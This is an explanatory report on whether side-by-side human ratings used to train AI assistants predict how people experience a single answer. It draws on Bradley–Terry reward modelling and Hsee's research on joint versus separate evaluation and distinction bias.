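# Do side-by-side human ratings predict how people experience a single AI answer?

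## How comparisons become a score, and what the score leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on human judgements of its answers. These judgements are usually comparisons, in which a paid rater reads a question and two or more answers and picks the best one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and use them to train the assistant to give the kind of answer raters prefer.

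Most people who use the finished product receive one answer to their question and act on it without comparing it to another. Whether the raters' comparisons predict how people experience that one answer has to be tested. Psychology gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people can rank the same two options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. A short answer gives six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. A long answer gives the same times, a table by egg size and a note about cooking at altitude. A rater who sees both may well prefer the long answer because the short one lacks the note. But a cook at sea level who sees only the short answer won't miss the note, while one who sees only the long answer has to search it for the boiling time.

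In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call the rater's situation joint evaluation, in which a person judges two or more options together. The cook is in separate evaluation, judging one option without seeing the alternative. Their review covers many experiments in which preferences shifted between the two modes. Some found a preference reversal, where one option won in joint evaluation but the other got better marks in separate evaluation. They also treat the two modes as ends of a continuum. A house hunter who views homes one at a time but remembers last week's falls somewhere in between.

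### From rankings to an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a comparative rating, a judgment of which answer is better, for every pair of answers, so ranking four answers gives six comparative ratings and ranking nine gives 36.

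OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judged the answers at this stage, so the language model learned from whatever the raters' side-by-side comparisons had put into the score, whether useful or distorted.

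OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted from its earlier version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the ideal result of this kind of training, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β). Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores one point more than a rival, its odds against that rival grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5.

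A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, generate n answers, and return the one with the highest reward-model score, a method called best-of-n.

InstructGPT is old by the field's standards, but training on comparisons is still common. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. They keep single ratings, which score one answer on a fixed scale (such as 4 out of 5), as supplementary data.

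### The formula and its missing zero

The step from "this answer is better" to a number relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Statistical work on paired comparisons had its most notable uses in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred:

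P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

Training runs the formula backwards. The developer knows which answer the rater preferred and looks for scores that make the recorded preferences probable. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, a penalty that it tries to reduce:

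loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The program adjusts the reward model's internal settings to lower the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs whose order the model had most wrong have the most influence on the adjustment.

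Both expressions depend only on the difference between the scores. If one answer scores 2 and its rival scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is 0.37, and the preference for the first answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the scores were 102 and 101 instead, the difference, the preference and the loss would all be the same, so the developer couldn't work out which pair of scores is right from any number of comparisons between answers to that prompt. Zhao proves that this holds for any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, not how satisfied people are with any one answer.

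Developers therefore set the zero by hand. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero. A score of 0 then meant that an answer was about as good, by this measure, as a contractor's, which doesn't show that a user would be content with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that using a score as a probability, for example to decide when a system should hand a question to a stronger model, requires a separate calibration step.

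Raters could in principle compare answers to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement to stay within one prompt. Such comparisons would put scores for different prompts on a common scale. However, adding the same constant to every score would still leave the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the absolute level of the scores would remain unknown.

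The score's lack of a fixed zero does little harm in training. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer wins in best-of-n, and in Zhao's ideal solution the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The lack of a zero becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how a user will feel.

### Three ways to miss

A score learned from comparisons can fail to predict how people evaluate an answer on its own because people weigh attributes differently when they see only one answer, because the size of a difference is misjudged, or because comparisons don't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. This division is this report's own, and it is useful because each failure needs different evidence and a different repair.

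People weigh attributes differently in comparisons and single answers when a quality that decides the comparison is hard to notice in one answer alone. Hsee (1996) explained such shifts by evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether an attribute's value is good without a comparison. In the egg example, a reader with one answer can easily tell that it is long but has trouble telling that it omits something. A reward model trained on the raters' choices would then rank the two answers in the wrong order for the cooks.

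A reward model can hide this failure because it takes one answer at a time as input, which resembles separate evaluation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's reward stays the same whatever alternatives were available. But *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not fit that model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. Two developers could ask the same raters about different selections of answers and end up with different reward models.

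Even when scores rank answers correctly, the gaps between them can be misleading. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so it measures how consistently raters choose the preferred answer, not how much they benefit from it. Suppose two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, and 95% of raters choose the one without it. The fitted gap is 2.9. Now suppose one answer would save its reader an afternoon, but raters find this hard to judge and only 60% choose it. The gap is 0.4. A developer who read the gaps as benefits would value correcting the spelling about seven times as highly as saving the afternoon.

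Joint evaluation may add its own distortion through distinction bias, the tendency to see two options as more different when judging them together than when judging them apart. Hsee and colleagues warn that people comparing options can be overly sensitive to a difference they might not even detect if they evaluated each option separately. A product team could therefore accept slower or longer answers for the sake of a difference its users do not notice.

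A reward model trained on comparisons can get the order of answers and every gap between them right without showing how good any of them is. A rater who picks the better of two useless answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Judging options side by side can also change how good they seem. Hsee and colleagues describe work by Hsee and Leclerc in which low-quality products became more desirable, and high-quality products less so, when people judged them together instead of separately, though the order of the options did not reverse. Ratings of single answers could show how good each answer is, provided the raters were in the same position as the user.

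### Mode and response

Finding out which failure has occurred is hard because studies usually differ in both mode (whether people judge the options together or separately) and response (whether they choose an option or give a score).

Hsee and colleagues credit a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White with the original demonstration of a joint–separate reversal. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, while another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two side by side, 75% chose the $600 settlement as more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split a higher acceptability rating. Because participants chose between settlements in one condition and rated them in the other, the change in response format could have contributed to the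 reversal.

Hsee later asked for the same kind of response in both conditions, so the reversal came only from whether people saw the options together or separately. Participants played the owner of a consulting firm and named the salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one offered $32,700 to the candidate with better grades and $26,800 to the experienced one.

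The way people are asked to respond can also change their preferences on its own. In a 1997 experiment described in the same review, Nowlis and Simonson showed all participants several products together, so everyone was in joint evaluation. Participants who had to choose one product favoured cheap models such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones such as a $179 Panasonic.

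The table separates the two factors, with a case from consumer or everyday life and a chatbot case in each cell.

| | Response: a choice | Response: a score |
|---|---|---|
| **Together (joint evaluation)** | Choosing one microwave from several; voting for the better of two chatbot answers | Rating one's intention to buy each of several microwaves on view; scoring each answer from 1 to 7 with its rivals on the screen |
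| **Apart (separate evaluation)** | Accepting or rejecting a house as it comes on the market; a thumbs up or down on the only answer received | Naming a salary for a candidate without seeing the other; scoring one answer from 1 to 5 with no rival in view |

Studies can isolate the effect of the mode by comparing results within a column, or the effect of the response by comparing results within a row. Much of the evidence about chatbots compares votes between two answers with scores for one, which changes both the mode and the response, so either could explain a disagreement. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* shows why it helps to test more of the combinations. People in its experiments either chose a gamble to play or set a minimum selling price for it. When they evaluated gambles separately, they favoured the high-variance ones under both responses. Researchers had long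 attributed the conflict between choosing and pricing to the response, but this result suggests that the mode accounts for part of it.

Raters disagree with each other even when nothing has changed, so ordinary disagreement has to be ruled out before blaming either factor. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and differences over values among the sources of variation in such labels. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, add that preferences drift with experience, so the same person may answer differently next month.

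Suppose a study finds that single ratings from separate evaluation rank two answers in the same order as comparative ratings in 73% of cases. The 27% disagreement would not by itself show a large effect of the evaluation mode, because two InstructGPT raters, both using joint evaluation, disagreed about as often. The Bradley–Terry model also implies frequent disagreement. When two answers' scores differ by one point, each rater has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, so two independent raters will agree only 61% of the time.

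A sound study has a second group repeat the task in each mode to measure how often people disagree within the same mode. It then attributes disagreement between modes to the mode only where it exceeds that level. Averaging over many people also helps, because random disagreement tends to cancel out while a real effect of the mode remains. The salary experiment compared group averages, and the reversal was far larger than chance would explain.

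### What users report, and what does them good

Companies can observe separate evaluation at scale through A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product, so users see only one version and don't compare the two. The company then compares the groups' averages, such as the share of answers that received a thumbs up or the share of users who returned the following week. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the version, so a reliable difference between the averages is an effect of the version.

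This is close to what Hsee and colleagues regard as pure separate evaluation, where each person sees only one option and different people see different options. People who judge options one after another can remember the earlier ones. A regular user whose assistant changes overnight can likewise remember the old version, so new users give a cleaner test.

"A/B testing" also has a second meaning in the industry. Lambert uses "A/B testing in production" to describe ChatGPT's practice of showing a user two answers side by side. By the definitions used here, that is joint evaluation, even though the judge is a real user with a real question. It still matters that the judge is the user and not a paid rater. OpenAI acknowledged that the InstructGPT raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

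An A/B test removes the rival answer from view, but it is still limited by what the company measures. A thumbs up given seconds after an answer arrives records immediate satisfaction. Lasting benefit may become clear only later, when the student who was delighted with a finished essay sits the exam, or the patient finds out whether the reassuring advice was right. People can also want something and wish they didn't. Lambert and colleagues cite the economist Albert Hirschman's view that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes those preferences hard to measure.

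*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* rejects any general rule that separate evaluation is closer to benefit because it is closer to use. Joint evaluation can give too much weight to features that barely affect experience, but neither mode is reliable, and the better one depends on the goal. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes the trade-offs explicit.

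In a set of studies, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who taught little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh reviewed those studies in 1984 and suggested that students could judge a lecturer's manner in isolation but had no standard for judging content. He predicted that students who compared lectures would give more weight to content. If he was right, comparing lectures would have been a poor way to predict how much a student enjoyed a single one, but a better way to tell which was worth attending.

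## Two dictionaries: when the preferred option changes

Students who can't judge the content of a single lecture may also have trouble judging the size of a single dictionary. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music students looking for a music dictionary in a used-book shop, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The others saw only one, described as the shop's only music dictionary, and said how much they would pay for it.

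*Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, a Read the Sequences essay that discusses the experiment, gives the average prices. Students who saw both dictionaries offered $27 for the torn one and $19 for the like-new one. Students who saw only one offered $20 if it was torn and $24 if it was like new. Everyone answered in dollars, as in the salary experiment, so the only difference was whether students saw one dictionary or both.

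Hsee tested each gap with a t statistic, which divides the gap by its standard error, the amount it would typically vary between samples of students. A larger t is harder to attribute to chance. The $8 gap in joint evaluation had a t of 7.11 (p < .001). The $4 gap in separate evaluation had a t of only 1.69 (p = .1), so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if students valued the two dictionaries equally. Psychologists usually look for a probability below one in twenty.

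The test of the reversal itself, which compares the two gaps, was much stronger (t = 4.56, p < .001). The torn dictionary was priced $8 higher than the other in joint evaluation and $4 lower in separate evaluation, a swing of $12. These figures imply standard errors of about $1.10 for the joint gap, $2.40 for the separate gap and $2.60 for the swing. The joint gap is more precise because the same students priced both dictionaries, so a student who spends freely raises both prices without changing the difference. In separate evaluation, a few free spenders in one group can create a gap by chance.

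The experiment gives strong evidence that comparison changed the relative value of the dictionaries, but weaker evidence that the preference reversed, with the torn one worth less on its own. If students in separate evaluation had priced the two identically, the swing would still have been $8, about three standard errors, and the test would have come out significant. For AI assistants, training on raters' choices wastes some effort if users are indifferent between two answers that raters rank, but it makes the assistant worse for users if they have the opposite preference.

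### Why the order changes

Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but can tell that a torn cover is bad. In separate evaluation, the price therefore depends on the cover. A student who sees both dictionaries learns that one has twice as many entries as the other and takes that into account.

The evaluability hypothesis generalises this to any two options that trade off an attribute that is hard to evaluate independently against one that is easy. Under the hypothesis, the hard attribute has more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, and the easy attribute has less. If the preferred option changes, the option that is better on the hard attribute should therefore win in joint evaluation, and the other should win in separate evaluation. A reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis.

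An attribute is easy to evaluate when people know which of its values is average, which is the best available and which is the worst. Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students, who acted as admissions officers and rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing about how other applicants scored, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

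| What the student knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students given no background, the average rating was only 0.7 points higher for the best score than for the worst, a difference small enough to be chance. Students who knew the average score mainly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Among students who knew the range, ratings differed reliably across all four scores, and the gap between worst and best grew to 5.3 points. Each student saw only one applicant, so a sentence of background gave them much of the help that seeing a second applicant would have given.

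The same mechanism may explain a well-known puzzle in environmental surveys. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People had no idea how many bird deaths were normal, so a hundredfold increase barely changed what they offered.

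### Turning the reversal on and off

Hsee explained the reversal in the dictionary experiment after the fact, then used the hypothesis to make predictions. For the experiment in which students named salaries for two programmers, he expected grades to be easy to judge and experience, given as the number of programs written, to be hard. The 112 participants attended the same university as the imaginary candidates, so they knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant there. After naming a salary, those who had seen only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of each attribute, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

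The preference reversed in the predicted direction, mostly because the offer to the experienced candidate changed. Students offered that candidate $6,400 more when they could also see the rival with 10 programs, while the offer to the candidate with better grades was only $1,500 lower in joint evaluation. The dictionary result might have reflected a difference between yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a cover is torn, and numerical ones, such as the number of entries. This experiment ruled out that simpler explanation, because grades and experience are both numerical.

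A stronger test keeps the products the same and changes only how easy their attributes are to judge. Hsee gave 98 students the labels of two television sets. One scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. At first students knew only that higher numbers were better, so both attributes were hard to judge. They put a higher price on the clearer set whether they saw both sets or only one, though the gap could have been chance among those who saw only one. Hsee then explained that the warranty number was a length in months. Students who saw both sets still preferred the clearer one, but those who saw only one now tended to put a higher price on the set with the longer warranty.

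The last of the 1996 experiments made a hard-to-evaluate attribute easier to evaluate. Its 202 students priced two CD changers, machines that hold several discs and switch between them. One held 5 discs, with a total harmonic distortion of .003%, and the other held 20, with a distortion of .01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. In joint evaluation they offered $228 for the better-sounding machine and $204 for the larger one. In separate evaluation they offered $212 for the better-sounding machine and $256 for the larger one.

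Other students read one more sentence, which said that most CD changers had distortion ratings between .002% and .012%. These students valued the better-sounding machine more highly in both modes, at $222 versus $186 when they saw the machines together and $222 versus $177 when they saw only one. The added sentence only modestly raised students' average rating of how well they understood distortion, from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, but it turned the better-sounding machine's $44 disadvantage in separate evaluation into a $45 advantage.

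The table gives the tests for all four cases in which Hsee expected a reversal.

| Options | Winner together | Winner apart | Change between modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | More entries (t = 7.11, p < .001) | Intact cover (t = 1.69, p = .1) | t = 4.56, p < .001 |
| Programmers | More experience (t = 1.65, p = .1) | Better grades (t = 5.50, p < .001) | t = 4.94, p < .001 |
| Televisions, warranty in months | Clearer picture (t = 4.33, p < .001) | Longer warranty (t = 1.56, p = .12) | t = 3.47, p < .01 |
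| CD changers, no range given | Better sound (t = 1.96, p = .06) | More discs (t = 2.70, p < .01) | t = 3.32, p < .01 |

In every row, one of the two winning options has a lead that is not significant at the usual p < .05 level, so no single experiment firmly establishes both halves of a reversal. But the change between modes is reliable in all four experiments and always in the predicted direction, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

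The CD changer results also help distinguish evaluability from rival explanations such as the prominence principle, which psychologists developed to explain other preference reversals. It holds that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they compare options. Learning the range of distortion ratings removed the reversal, even though it doesn't make sound quality more important.

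Another rival explanation fits the dispute between neighbours, where people who saw both settlements chose $600 for themselves over an equal split. Bazerman and two co-authors proposed in 1998 that people judging one option follow what they want, such as equal treatment, while people comparing options lean towards what they think they should consider, such as the money. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may explain the neighbour result. They object that nobody could say in advance whether grades or programming experience is the "want" attribute, and that the proposal doesn't explain why giving people range information makes a reversal disappear.

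### More pieces, lower price

In all these experiments each option is better in one respect, so neither preference is a mistake. Someone may reasonably care more about a clean cover than about rare musical terms. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, ruled out this explanation by making one option better outright.

He asked 104 students to price tableware in a clearance sale at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces (dinner plates, bowls and dessert plates), all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set. Students who saw both sets offered $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller. When students saw only one set, those shown the larger offered $23.25, while those shown the smaller offered $32.69.

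Hsee's explanation again relies on what people can judge when they see only one option. Few students know whether 31 pieces is a good number, but everyone can see that a set with broken pieces is incomplete. Without another set to look at, the students compared the intact pieces with the total in the box.

He found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, offered $1.66. Those who saw only seven ounces piled above the rim of a five-ounce cup offered $2.26. Students who saw both offered more for the larger serving, $1.85 against $1.56. Unlike the 1996 experiments, the tableware and ice-cream studies found differences that were statistically significant by the usual standard both when people saw one option and when they saw both. *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* gives another example, from the economist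 John List. Adding three less valuable baseball cards to a package of ten valuable ones tends to lower its value when people judge each package separately and raise it when they judge the two together.

These were small studies of students, so repetition matters. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) registered their plan and then repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 participants. The three were the ice cream study, the tableware study and a study of gifts. In the gift study, people thought a friend was more generous for giving a $45 scarf, near the top of a shop's price range for scarves, than for giving a $55 coat, near the bottom of its price range for coats. The table shows the size of each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

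| Effect | 1998 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Apart: scarf seems more generous than coat | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Apart: smaller, overfilled ice cream is worth more | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Apart: smaller, intact tableware set is worth more | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Together: larger ice cream is worth more | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Together: larger tableware set is worth more | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result, that people rate the lesser option higher when they see only one, held up in all three studies. The expected preference for the better option when people see both held up less well. For the tableware sets, that preference was so small that its 95% interval, from −0.05 to 0.23, included zero. The 2023 figures for people who saw both options use a slightly different measure from the 1998 ones, so the size of the drop is only approximate. The replication didn't cover the dictionaries, programmers, televisions or CD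 changers.

A 2025 SIPS talk from the replication team, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, suggests that this pattern may undermine the proposed mechanism. If comparison makes the number of intact pieces easy to judge, people who see both sets should pay more for the larger one. But the hypothesis assumes people care about the attribute once they can judge it. Some buyers may notice the extra cups and still not want them, or not want to sort out nine broken pieces. On that reading, the result casts doubt on how much people value spare cups, not on the evaluability hypothesis. Either way, the clear preference for the smaller set in separate evaluation disappeared when people saw both, so the evaluation mode still made a difference, although it didn't reverse the order.

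### The same arithmetic for two answers

This invented example has two AI answers to one question. Answer A is thorough but reads awkwardly, so it scores 0.9 on coverage and 0.4 on polish. Answer B reads well but leaves things out, so it scores 0.5 on coverage and 0.8 on polish. The example assumes that a person's overall judgement of an answer is a weighted average of its coverage and polish scores.

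A rater who sees both answers can easily tell that B leaves things out, and gives coverage a weight of 0.7 and polish 0.3. A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and B scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, so the rater prefers A. A user who sees only one answer can't easily judge coverage, and gives it a weight of 0.2 and polish 0.8. A then scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 and B scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, so B has the higher score even though neither answer has changed.

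With these scores, A ranks higher when the weight on coverage is above 0.5, and B ranks higher when it is below. If users gave coverage a weight of 0.6, they would still prefer A, by 0.70 to 0.62, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices would rank the answers correctly for them. A difference between the modes therefore produces a wrong ranking only if the weights change enough and the answers involve a trade-off. If A were better on both coverage and polish, users would prefer it whatever the weights.

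The exam-score study suggests an explanation other than a change in weights, which is that users may care about coverage as much as raters do but can't tell good coverage from bad. Suppose the user keeps the rater's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but gives both answers 0.6 for coverage. A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.66, so B wins again. Pointing out what B omits will change users' minds if they couldn't see the omission, but not if they simply care less about coverage. The CD changer results support the explanation that people can't judge the attribute, at least for sound quality, because one sentence about the usual range was enough to change the order.

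### What a reader can judge alone

None of these experiments used AI answers, so we can only infer from dictionaries and televisions which attributes of an answer are hard to evaluate independently. Checking that inference requires tests in which people rate the same AI answers both singly and in pairs.

Completeness seems most like the number of entries in a dictionary. When a second answer mentions another side effect or tax exemption, readers can easily see that the first one left it out.

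Length is less clear. A reader can see that an answer runs to 400 words but may not know whether the question needs that many. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. On the other hand, the cook in the egg example could tell that the long answer was too long without seeing the short one. People who use an assistant every day probably also develop a sense of how long its answers usually are.

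Factual accuracy fits the hypothesis only loosely. The students knew how many entries the dictionary had but not whether that number was good. Someone reading a false statement knows that false statements are bad but doesn't know that this one is false. A second answer helps only if it disagrees with the first, and even then the reader has to find out which one is right.

Grammar, tone and layout are probably easy to judge without a second answer for comparison, and so is whether the assistant refused to answer. Like the torn cover, a refusal is either present or absent, and the user knows which is better. If this is right, raters comparing answers will give more weight to completeness than users do, and less to presentation.

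How easily people can evaluate an answer on its own depends on what they know. Hsee expected that people in the ice-cream trade might value the larger serving more even when they saw it alone, since they know what eight ounces is worth. Similarly, a tax adviser may spot a missing exemption in a single answer. If a developer hires experts to rate answers one at a time, the results could therefore be closer to joint evaluation by laypeople than to an ordinary user's experience. Showing raters examples of excellent and terrible answers, so that they know the range, might have a similar effect. Their ratings would be better informed but might be worse at predicting an uninformed user's satisfaction.

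### Whether either mode deserves trust

Hsee gives the example of a company choosing between two versions of a software application. It can run an A/B test, giving each version to a different group and comparing the groups' satisfaction, or it can give both versions to one group and ask which is more satisfying. He argues that having one group compare both is better for finding the version of higher objective quality, because comparison reveals subtle differences. The A/B test may be better for predicting what customers will experience, because most of them will use one version without thinking about the other. Hsee also describes a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two drafts. Even a critic with exactly the readers' tastes could recommend the wrong draft, because readers will see only the published one.

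This assigns each mode a separate use, but it assumes that the experience of someone who sees one option is worth predicting. Suppose a traveller asks whether a passport with four months left on it is acceptable for a trip. One answer confidently says yes, and another correctly says that the destination requires six months. A rater who sees both will notice the conflict and can look up the rule. A traveller who sees only the first will be pleased with it until they learn at the airport that it was wrong. The rater's judgement differs from the traveller's because the rater has learned something, so it would be odd to correct it to match the traveller's. Comparison can also fail. If both answers contain the same error, comparing them won't reveal it, and a confident wrong answer can make a rater doubt a correct one.

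In *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "far too simple" to conclude that joint evaluation is more reliable because it offers more information, which is the usual argument for it. Joint evaluation can give too much weight to features that barely affect experience. It can also distort judgement because the characteristic people focus on depends on which rival an option is compared with.

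Sunstein argues that people are open to manipulation whether they evaluate options together or separately, though for different reasons. Hsee's advice to sellers shows how this could work, since it improves a product's chance of success without improving the product. He advises a manufacturer to advertise its product next to a rival's if it is better on a hard-to-evaluate attribute and worse on an easy one, and to advertise it alone if the reverse is true. He gives the same advice to job applicants, who may be able to arrange an interview on the same day as a competitor or on a different one.

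Sunstein thinks the choice between joint and separate evaluation should depend on goals such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination and deterring wrongdoing. One of his examples is an election between a candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction and one who would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The first tends to do better in joint evaluation and the second in separate evaluation. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* points out that once a president is in office, people judge their performance separately. So the qualities that win an election may differ from those that later make a president popular, and it isn't obvious that popularity should determine which qualities voters ought to have considered.

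Sunstein thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy. In suitable circumstances, he would prefer "global evaluation", which would consider the wider set of alternatives and so avoid depending on one contrast, but he concedes that it is often not feasible. Comparing two AI answers falls far short of global evaluation, because the rater sees only two of the many answers the model could have given.

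## Choosing and living with the choice: when differences look too large

A rater can pick the better of two answers and still be wrong about how much the choice matters. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, tested whether people who compare several outcomes can predict how happy each would make someone who gets only that one. In their example, a job hunter chooses between a tedious job at $70,000 a year and an interesting one at $60,000. The extra $10,000 looks important while she compares the offers. Once she starts work, she seldom thinks about the salary she turned down, but she notices every day whether the job is tedious.

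### Poems, words and chocolate

In the first study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how they would feel about each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each saw one figure and said how they would feel about it.

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
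| Average happiness, all four figures in view | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Average happiness, one figure in view | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them 5.2 points happier than 80 sales. Among students who saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. But the comparison group underestimated the difference between no sales and 80 sales. They expected it to be 1.7 points, and it was 5.0 among students who saw only one figure.

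Nobody in that study sold a book, so the second study used a real, if minor, experience. Of its 360 students, four groups each read a list of 10 or 25 words, all negative (such as "hatred") or all positive (such as "love"), and then reported how they felt. Another group compared the four tasks in advance and predicted that they would be happier after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.73 versus 6.03), and unhappier after 25 negative words than after 10 (3.33 versus 4.00). Among the students who read the words, the length of the list made no reliable difference. The comparison group predicted a difference of 2.03 points between 10 negative and 10 positive words, close to the 2.07 points in the readers' reports.

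Four more groups predicted their feelings about one list without hearing of the others, and their answers resembled those of the readers. So the errors seem to come from seeing the tasks together, not from predicting. This result is relevant to a wider dispute about whether people overestimate their future feelings. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues attribute much of that overestimation to a flaw common to most questionnaires on the subject. Such a flaw should also have distorted the predictions about a single list, but those resembled the readers' answers.

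The third study is the closest to the position of a paid rater, because some participants chose for other people. It involved 243 students in China and two packages. One package was writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was writing about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. One group chose for themselves. Another chose for students who would never learn there was an alternative, and was told to pick whatever would make those students happiest. Two more groups each received one package without choosing.

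In both choosing groups, 65% picked the failure task with the large chocolate. Yet students who were given that package without choosing rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to +4, while those given the success task and the small chocolate rated theirs at 2.41. People who chose for others had expected the large chocolate to give 2.2 points more happiness than the small one, but the ratings from students who ate them didn't reliably differ. For the writing tasks, the choosers expected a gap of 2.7 points, smaller than the actual 4.5. The tests that Hsee and Zhang report imply a difference of about 3.0 standard deviations between the tasks and less than 0.3 between the chocolates.

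The choosers might have known that the success would be more pleasant and picked the bigger chocolate for some other reason, such as getting more for their time. To check, the researchers asked another 33 students which package would make other people happier, and 66% named the failure with the large chocolate. Hsee and Zhang conclude that agents such as lawyers, parents and policymakers can choose badly for others even when they mean well and have the same tastes, because the agent compares the options while the other person experiences only one.

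### Degree and kind

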